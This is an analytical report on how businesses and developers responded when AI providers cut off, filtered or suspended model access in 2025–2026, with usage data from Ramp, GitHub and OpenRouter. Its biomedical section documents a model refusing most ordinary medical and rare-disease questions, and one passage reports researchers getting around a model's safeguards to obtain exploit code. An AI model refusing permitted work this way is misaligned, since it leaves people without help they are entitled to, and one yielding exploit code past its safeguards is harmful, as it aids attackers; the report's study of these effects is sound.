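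Programmers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor. This might even have strengthened OpenAI's control. As IDC points out, each programmer would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which would make it easier to trace misuse to a person than when all the traffic came through Cursor.

The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now carries the whole GPT-6 family. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the deal will also open Astra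 to more developers and businesses. Cursor's users went about three months without OpenAI's newest models but kept the ones they already had. Neither company has said how many users switched in anticipation of the cut-off.

Anthropic followed no obvious rule in the two disputes. It cut Windsurf's access to its models because a rival was about to buy the company, yet offered Cursor more access after a different rival, SpaceX, had bought it. IDC suspects the difference was that Anthropic gets some of its computing power from SpaceX. If so, to judge its risk of being cut off, a coding company needs to know both a provider's published terms and what its owner and its supplier are selling each other.

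### Where the excluded customers could go

| Customers | Notice | Main replacements available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in Italy, 2023 | None | ChatGPT itself, through tools that hide location | Access back after four weeks |
| Developers in China, 2024 | About two weeks | Domestic models, mostly closed; OpenAI's through Azure for some firms | Block remained |
| Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | None | Chinese open-weight models; other American closed models if outside China | Rule remained |
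| Windsurf, 2025 | Less than a week | Claude through other hosts; Gemini | Direct access back after about six weeks |
| Cursor, 2026 | Two and a half months | Claude, Gemini, Grok and Cursor's own model | Cut-off cancelled |

The coding companies lost, or expected to lose, one supplier while its competitors still wanted to sell to them. Developers in mainland China faced being cut off by all the leading American providers at once, except through Azure. Their position was closer to Huawei's under US export controls than to that of the Indian firms during the lockdowns.

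The Chinese companies' offerings also changed. In 2024 the obvious replacement for GPT was a closed domestic model. By September 2025 several Chinese labs were publishing the parameters of their best models, so the obvious replacement for Claude was open-weight. Excluded customers could therefore end up with a model that nobody could recall just by choosing the best one on offer, without any new wish to escape supervision. Zhipu could still monitor customers who used GLM-4.5 through its subscription, but nobody has counted how many downloaded the model and ran it privately.

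The same difference should apply to the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5. The order covered every country outside the United States but only Anthropic's newest models, so most of those users could still buy older Anthropic models or rivals' closed models.

Providers restored access wherever the two sides could settle the objection or the objection no longer applied. A provider loses revenue during a cut-off, so it has a reason to negotiate with a customer of Cursor's size. A ten-person startup funded by a rival would have much less bargaining power, and its cut-off might never be reported. The two coding cases may make exclusion by owner look more temporary than it usually is.

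### Why Cursor built on an open-weight model

Cursor had moved some of its work to an open-weight model five months before OpenAI's notice. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor.

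The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it ran efficiently and did well on internal tests. Those tests measured how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about programming and how well it tracked a program's state. These reasons explain why Cursor preferred Kimi to other open-weight models, but not why it wanted its own model.

Cost is a strong explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the prices and the scores on Cursor's own benchmark.

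| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | 63.9 |

Cursor was buying models from companies that competed with it. It reportedly estimated that a customer paying $200 a month for Claude Code could use about $5,000 worth of computing. A company that pays Anthropic's normal prices can't match that offer, and Cursor was already losing money on its consumer subscriptions. It would have needed a cheaper model even if Anthropic had promised to supply it forever. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* lists Cursor among companies that turned to Chinese models to cut their bills. The successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same Kimi parameters, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked second on cost per task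 in independent tests.

The evidence that fear drove Cursor to build its own model is weaker. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* describes an "emergency" staff meeting on January 5, 2026, at which Truell said Cursor needed to build its own model, and links the meeting to the growing risk of depending on Anthropic. The account comes from unnamed employees. The meeting also can't have started the project, because Cursor had released the first Composer in October 2025. The risk of dependence could mean that Anthropic would refuse to sell to Cursor, as it had largely done to Windsurf, or that it would keep selling while undercutting Cursor's prices. The evidence from March describes the second risk.

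Cursor's managers surely knew what had happened to Windsurf, and it may have made them more willing to pay for training. But Kimi is cheap, Cursor can alter it, and nobody can withdraw it, so the choice doesn't show whether cost or the risk of losing access worried them more. Cursor chose Kimi before OpenAI gave notice, so the notice can't have been the cause. SpaceX had also not yet agreed to buy the company.

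Composer 2 also shows that users may not choose how controlled their model is. Cursor runs Composer as a closed product, so it can monitor use and withdraw the model, but it is responsible for safeguards that Anthropic or OpenAI would otherwise have applied. At first, Cursor didn't tell customers that the model was based on Kimi. According to The Decoder, this came out only after Kimi employees examined the model, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". Until then, a programmer who picked Composer could have moved to an altered open-weight model without knowing it.

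## February to June 2026: customers who met safety limits on use

Windsurf lost access to Claude because of the company that was about to buy it, but a customer that runs into a safety limit can usually keep the model by giving up one use of it.

In the first half of 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude in ways Anthropic had prohibited. Over the same period, biologists, doctors and security researchers either could not access Anthropic's newest models or found that the models refused much of their ordinary work.

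### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

By early 2026, the US military had come to depend on Claude. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of the model. Some of this work ran inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir.

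In contract talks, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the department rejected these terms because it wanted software it could use for "all lawful purposes".

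The talks collapsed on February 27. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then called the company a supply chain risk. Semafor notes that the government usually reserves this label for firms from unfriendly countries, such as Huawei. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and host Claude.

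The letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a defense contract. An aircraft maker would have to keep Claude out of its work on a fighter jet, but could still use it to design airliners.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Her order blocked the measures challenged in her court, including the instruction to contractors. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case,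 and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The appeals court majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That reasoning matters for any customer that worries about a provider's control. Switching to another closed model would not completely remove the danger, and only running an open-weight model on the customer's own computers would do so.

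### What replaced Claude

The department replaced Claude with other closed models. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break, and xAI's Grok took over some of the classified work. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini at the end of August on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work.

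xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard a few days before the break. OpenAI accepted it too, but said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and that Sam Altman admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also said that it would keep its own safety filters running and involve security-cleared staff, and argued that its deal was safer than Anthropic's had been. If that is right, the work that moved to ChatGPT lost little protection, but the work that moved to Grok probably lost the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

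Those exceptions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had limited means of checking compliance because it could not monitor use on classified networks the way it monitors ordinary accounts. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The department was therefore under little monitoring, and leaving mostly freed it from a rule and the risk that Anthropic would enforce it.

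This is still the clearest case of a large customer leaving a provider to escape a safety limit. It supports the claim that limits push customers away, but it is weaker evidence that those customers move to less controlled models. The department could choose from several capable closed models, and at least one seller was willing to drop the limit. A customer does not need to give up a supported, frontier-level service for an open-weight model if a rival provider will agree to its terms.

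Some of the work would have left Claude anyway. The department launched GenAI.mil with Gemini in December 2025 and had announced plans to add ChatGPT and Grok by January, before the talks collapsed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. But in February he was also planning to make commercial models, including Claude, more widely available to the military. Without the dispute, Claude would probably have become one of several models. The dispute therefore displaced only the work that Claude would otherwise have kept, and nobody outside the department can say how much that was.

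The move took most of a year. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would need more than a month just to begin replacing the tools used in operations in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. In early June the department was still testing replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the classified work was finished, and later that month the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It could take this long because Anthropic had offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. In April one part of the department, the National Security Agency, was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

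Michael called the result "great" and said soldiers on Maven liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had pushed for the change, so he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and using it to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. Most of that gap probably comes from the tools around the model, since this official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. If any of the work done at home was government work, it was still covered by Anthropic's safeguards but no longer by the department's.

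### Businesses kept buying

Companies had no such quarrel with Anthropic, since very few of them want to build autonomous weapons or surveil a whole population. Most saw the dispute as a sign of how dependable Anthropic was as a supplier. A day after Anthropic sued, its lawyer told Judge Lin that more than 100 enterprise customers had expressed doubts about continuing and that a financial services company had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

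These doubts, like the inquiries from OpenAI's customers in November 2023, are not evidence that anyone left. Anthropic was also asking a judge for urgent help, so it had reason to emphasize how much business it might lose.

Military contractors had a better reason to leave than other firms, but even they reacted calmly in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected little impact because it already used several AI vendors, and that Microsoft would keep offering Anthropic's models for work unrelated to defense. Having several vendors let Lockheed comply quickly and avoid a hurried search for a replacement, in which a company might not look closely at safeguards.

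Ramp's data on payments by US businesses show no mass departure of customers from Anthropic. The share of firms paying the company rose by roughly 5 percentage points in February, 6 in March and 4 in April, when it reached 34.4% and passed OpenAI's. Almost all of February came before the label, so Anthropic was already growing quickly for other reasons, and the dispute did not visibly change its pace. In early March the company was on track for almost $20 billion in annual revenue, more than double its rate in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

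A company can lose sales even while it is growing fast. By September Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, though companies list every plausible danger in such documents. Ramp counts paying firms, not dollars, so its figures would hardly change if these losses came from a few government agencies and large contractors.

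The dispute may also have brought customers in. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after Hegseth's announcement, while some ChatGPT users were publicly cancelling over OpenAI's deal. Those users were moving toward the provider with the stricter rule. It is unclear how many businesses did the same, because the publicity, better programming tools and the label all came within the same few months, and there is no group of firms unexposed to the news to compare against. At most, Ramp's figures can rule out a large net loss of business customers. They cannot distinguish between a small gain, a small loss and no effect.

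### A model for selected organizations

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The first members included Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organizations took part at first, and about 200 by early June.

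Customers outside the program kept the models they already had. None of them had built work on Mythos Preview, so it is a weak test of whether shocks drive customers away. But security teams that weren't chosen now knew that other companies, including some competitors, had a better tool.

Some excluded organizations looked for another supplier. After European banks failed to get access, the French company Mistral began developing a model of its own. Mistral has released many open-weight models, but it could keep this one closed. As US export controls did in China, the exclusion created demand that a company under different rules could try to meet, but in this case the replacement did not exist yet.

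Open-weight models could already do a little of the same work. One outside test gave eight of them the piece of code that contained a flaw Anthropic had publicized, and all eight spotted it, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Spotting a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it in a complete operating system, so the test shows only that defenders had a partial substitute.

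For many software maintainers, fixing flaws was a bigger problem than finding them. Glasswing's first 50 members reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, organizations had disclosed only about 10% of the flaws and fixed fewer than 1%. A maintainer who already has many unfixed flaws gains little from an unrestricted model that finds more.

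### How Fable 5's filters work

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, was the first model of this class that anyone could buy. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for approved users, but with extra filters. These are small automated systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a filter flags a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

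Users' rates varied widely around that average. On Hua's programming benchmark, the rate was one run in five. A biologist might trigger the filters all day and a novelist never. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise filter.

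Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for building competing AI models, without notifying users or handing their requests to another model. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Customers won't leave because of a limit they don't notice, but once they have read about it, they may wonder whether it caused any poor answer they get. The AI developers it was aimed at are also among the customers best able to run an open-weight model themselves.

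### What refusals did to biomedical scores

The most detailed measurements of the biology filter come from Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same eight sets of medical questions and marked the answers against fixed keys. They also recorded each refusal separately, which most such tests don't do.

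Raw accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, so a refusal counts as a mistake. Scored accuracy excludes the questions it refused. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 and got 1,015 right. Its raw accuracy was 79.7% (1,015 ÷ 1,273), and its scored accuracy was 96.6% (1,015 ÷ 1,051).

Okonkwo and colleagues write that Fable 5's raw accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower than that of the other models on MedQA and PubMedQA, a test of reading biomedical papers. Their detailed results show a gap of about 7 to 16 points. The gap disappears when refused questions are excluded.

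The scored figures slightly overstate Fable 5's relative accuracy, because they compare its accuracy on the questions it accepted with the other models' accuracy on every question. The comparison would be unfair if Fable 5 had refused mainly hard questions. This is a minor concern on MedQA, where the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. On PubMedQA, only about a third of Fable 5's misses were questions that all three answered correctly.

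Neither score reflects the performance that users of Claude's own apps would have seen, because Opus 4.8 would have answered the blocked questions. The fourth column of the table gives an estimated score for those users, assuming Opus 4.8 does as well on the blocked questions as on the whole test.

| Test | Fable 5, raw | Fable 5, scored | Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering refused questions | Opus 4.8 alone |
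|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | 65.0% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |

With the fallback working, these users would have lost less than 2 points to the filter, so they would have had almost no reason to look for another model, open-weight or not.

In the study, however, the fallback never happened. The system listed Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refusals, and many of the responses were empty. The likely explanation is a setting, described in *Behold Mythos!*, that lets customers choose whether Fable 5 refuses flagged requests or passes them to Opus 4.8. A developer whose program is set to refuse gets no answer and has to send the question elsewhere, perhaps to Opus 4.8 or to whichever model a routing service lists next. The default setting may therefore have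 more effect than the filter's strictness on how much blocked work leaves Anthropic.

The worst results came from RareBench, which asks for the ten most likely rare diseases given a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Most were ordinary descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases, and asking in plainer words removed only one in ten refusals. A geneticist with such patients could not use Fable 5 for this task in early July. Opus 4.8 refused none of the cases and named the right disease first in 27.4% of them, almost the same share as GPT-5. A doctor whose request was refused could go back to Opus 4.8, the model used the month before, without losing anything.

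Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether the documented biology filter or something else had caused the refusals, because the content looked so harmless. Anthropic's later account of its launch mostly settles that question. It also shows that the findings are out of date, because on August 7 the company introduced a narrower filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and made Opus 5 the fallback for biology. Users should now get far more help with lab results, symptoms and coursework.

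### Where the blocked users went

No published figures show how many biologists or security researchers left Anthropic because of the filters, or how many applied for special access. The available evidence is about their options, and the best option changed from month to month.

In June and July an older model was the obvious choice. It required no application, and Claude's own apps switched users automatically. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, which gave customers another reason to switch. The price difference also makes it hard to tell why customers later left. A laboratory that stopped using Fable 5 in July might have been tired of refusals, decided that Opus was good enough at half the price, or lost confidence after the government suspended the model only three days into its release.

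Professional researchers had a harder choice. Even after the August change, Fable 5 kept passing questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Using Opus meant going without the new abilities these researchers wanted. They are the most likely to have tried an open-weight model, but only if it was better than Opus at their work, because otherwise switching would have removed the filter without giving them stronger help.

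Trusted access is meant to solve this problem. A provider checks who someone is and what they do, then relaxes particular filters for that person while keeping the rest. Anthropic runs its program for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. The program gives approved scientists Claude Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research. When Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on September 1, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the first participants had joined and that it hoped to admit more scientists soon. A biologist with a legitimate need therefore had few ways to get the full model for nearly three months after Fable 5's launch.

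Security researchers had more options by that time. The Cyber Verification Program gave approved applicants Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. Fable 5.1 could now look for flaws in software, though it still passed requests to develop attacks to an Opus model. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code. It also sold a scanning service based on Mythos 5.1, and in October it began offering free scans to qualifying open-source projects. Maintainers who use these services get a list of flaws without controlling the model, so they have less need to choose between a blocked model and an unmonitored one.

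Anthropic made most of these changes after complaints, and presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' objections about price, safeguards and data-retention rules. So at least some blocked users stayed and argued. But a provider hears mainly from customers it still has, and those who left had less reason to explain why.

Anthropic relaxed the biology filter on August 7 and the cybersecurity filter on September 1, and the gap between those dates offers a way to measure what customers who didn't speak up did. If blocked biologists had been turning to open-weight models, those models' share of biology requests on a platform such as OpenRouter should have fallen after the first date, while their share of cybersecurity requests stayed on its earlier path until the second. Each field would be the comparison group for the other. The test would miss people who had moved to their own servers,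 and some who left might not have noticed the change. But it would separate the effect of filters from that of price better than anything published so far.

Location also limits who can use trusted access. In September only some US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit partners abroad. A vaccine researcher in Boston could hope for early approval, while a colleague in Lyon doing the same work had to wait, use Opus or find another provider's model.

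## June and July 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer because of a government order. Before the order, filters had blocked only particular requests.

### The order and how it ended

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its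 other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Asianet Newsable.

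Sources give the length of the suspension as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to June 30, when the government lifted the controls, or to July 1, when Anthropic restored Fable 5. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after government approval on June 26. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post, says access returned on July 3, but Anthropic's notice and a news report from the time, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), both give the date as July 1.

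Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on the model through July 7, and after that they would have to buy credits to keep using it.

Subscribers would have lost their included access even without the order. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at launch it would remove Fable 5 from subscription plans on June 23 and charge credits for it until it had enough capacity. So for the last eight days of June, subscribers were missing a model they would have had to pay extra to use.

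### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was suspended, the government also slowed the release of its main new competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

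On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not to need government approval for each customer. The administration lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

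This disrupted customers less than the suspension did, because nobody lost a model they were already using and most waited less than two weeks for the new one. But from June 26 to July 1, few customers could use the newest model from either company. A developer who had lost Fable 5 and wanted a closed replacement had to use an older model, such as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If restrictions at several providers push customers toward open-weight models, the effect should have been strongest during those days.

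### What 297 developers did

The main group in Hua's GitHub study is 297 developers whose pull requests (proposed code changes) named Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group is 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects accepted 95% of the first group's pull requests while Fable 5 was available and 90% during the suspension. If the control group's acceptance rate fell by 2 points over the same days, perhaps because of a holiday, losing the model would explain only 3 of the 5 points. The two groups looked similar in the two weeks before the launch, which makes the comparison more believable.

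Hua found that losing Fable 5 made little difference to how much finished work developers produced. With the model available, the share of pull requests accepted within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. Members of the Fable 5 group also didn't slow down, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

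In a sample that Hua checked, developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves. Acceptance therefore shows that developers were satisfied with their code, but it is a weak measure of the code's quality. It is still useful for predicting who will leave, because a developer who is satisfied with the results from Opus 4.8 has little reason to look for another supplier.

The figures on model use are simple before-and-after shares with no control group. Among the main group's pull requests with a Claude label, 82.3% named Fable 5 while it was available before the suspension, 0.9% during the suspension, and only 26.9% after it returned. Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6% during the suspension.

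These shares exclude work done with other companies' models. If a developer moved half of their work to GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, those pull requests would carry no Claude label and would not be counted. The 74.6% therefore means only that developers who kept using Claude, and kept labeling their work, mostly went back to the next-best model. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of Fable 5 users stayed with Anthropic.

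### The missing labels

Combining these model shares with the share of pull requests that had any Claude label gives a rough breakdown of everything the Fable 5 group did.

| Label on the pull request | Before launch | Fable 5 available | Suspension | After return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Other Claude label | 6.7% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| No Claude label | 93.3% | 83.5% | 93.3% | 91.9% |

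The unlabeled share was also 93.3% before the launch, so its rise during the suspension doesn't show that a tenth of the work left Anthropic. Hua suggests that developers did more work with the new model in its first three days and labeled that work more often. Hua also included only developers who opened a labeled pull request in those three days, which would have raised the labeled share for those days.

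The group's total output fits this explanation. By Hua's counts, these developers opened roughly 1,350 unlabeled pull requests a day before the launch and 1,420 a day during the suspension, about 5% more. A large move from labeled Claude work to other companies' tools should have produced a larger increase. But a switch from unlabeled Claude use to unlabeled GLM use would not have changed these numbers.

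### Why Fable 5 recovered only partly

The launch figure of 82.3% is a poor baseline for the later 26.9%, because the group includes only people who used Fable 5 in those three days, many of them probably to try it out. Some would have gone back to a cheaper model within weeks even without the suspension, so the drop doesn't show that most users tried something else and preferred it.

The second figure is also too low. After the return, another 33.7% of the group's labeled pull requests were marked as Claude-assisted but had no model name, and 82% of those came from one developer who used a custom label. Excluding all pull requests that had no model name, Fable 5's share was about 41%.

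Several other changes happened in the same two weeks. Anthropic released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and American developers had a holiday on July 4. The limits on subscribers discouraged routine use of Fable 5, and the stricter filter sent some programming requests to Opus 4.8. From July 9, developers could give their hardest problems to GPT-5.6, which would have left mostly easier, Opus-level work under the Claude label. The government's order caused the stricter filter, but the other changes would probably have happened anyway, so the partial recovery is weak evidence that the suspension did lasting damage.

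### Recalculating OpenRouter's June figures

*Quantitative Analysis*, published around July 2, grouped the models on OpenRouter by company and concluded that GLM, Zhipu's family of open-weight models, had taken Anthropic's lost business. Its main evidence is that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% to 17.6% while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

Anthropic's 20.7% share was from the week Fable 5 launched. The week before, it was 19.1%, so about half of the 3.1-point fall only reversed the launch-week rise. OpenRouter was also growing quickly. The token counts in the table below are each share multiplied by the platform's total, except where *Quantitative Analysis* gives the count.

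| Week in June | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) | GLM's share as listed | GLM's share from daily counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 | 6.7% | about 7% |

Anthropic handled 5% fewer tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June than in the launch week, but about 23% more than in the week before the launch. OpenRouter customers were therefore using Claude more without Fable 5 than they had before its launch.

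The last two columns differ because the listed GLM share seems to count only GLM-5.2, which did not exist in early June. A separate table on the same page shows the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day at that time, or 1.8% of the platform. With both versions included, GLM's share peaked in the week of GLM-5.2's release, when people were trying it, and then slipped. (The daily table has no entry for Sunday, June 21, so the third row assumes that it matched Saturday.)

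The analysis may also have covered a different set of models each week. The shares of the eight companies in the table add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves almost no room for Alibaba, Moonshot or xAI, but only 95% in the last week. A change of about a point could therefore be an error.

### GLM-5.2 and the suspension

Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on June 15 or 16, depending on the source, and *Quantitative Analysis* dates the release of its parameters to June 17. The paper also places the announcement one day after the ban, but the gap was three or four days. Because the ban and the release of GLM-5.2 were so close together, a weekly chart can't separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from that of a strong, cheap new competitor.

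The daily counts help a little to separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's release, because Fable 5 was off for three full days before GLM-5.2 had any traffic. Developers who wanted an open-weight replacement could have used GLM-5.1 on those days, but it handled only 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, June 15, all below its earlier average of 63 billion. Traffic rose sharply only when GLM-5.2 arrived, and on June 17 the two versions together handled about 600 billion tokens.

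The suspension alone therefore caused no visible surge in work sent to GLM, though the test covers only three days, including a weekend, and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to attract people who had just lost the best model available. The suspension could still have made developers more eager to try GLM-5.2 when it came out.

The size of GLM's growth also suggests that most of it didn't come from Anthropic. Between the launch week and the last week of June, GLM gained about 1.9 trillion tokens a week, while Anthropic lost 0.3 trillion. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion, so a move to closed models could also account for Anthropic's entire loss. Because the figures are net totals, they don't show whether any particular customer switched.

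If Anthropic had kept its pre-launch share of 19.1%, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week of June instead of 5.6 trillion. The difference is about 1.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, and some of it went to closed rivals. This is only a rough estimate of the traffic Anthropic lost on OpenRouter because of the suspension. It could be too low, because Fable 5 might have raised Anthropic's share further if it had stayed available, or too high, because American closed models had been losing share since January. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together were already down to 33% in the week before the launch.

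OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the affected work because, as the investor Tunguz notes, they don't cover traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If someone used Fable 5 in the Claude app and then tried GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, the data would show new GLM use but no matching loss for Anthropic.

### Customers and spending

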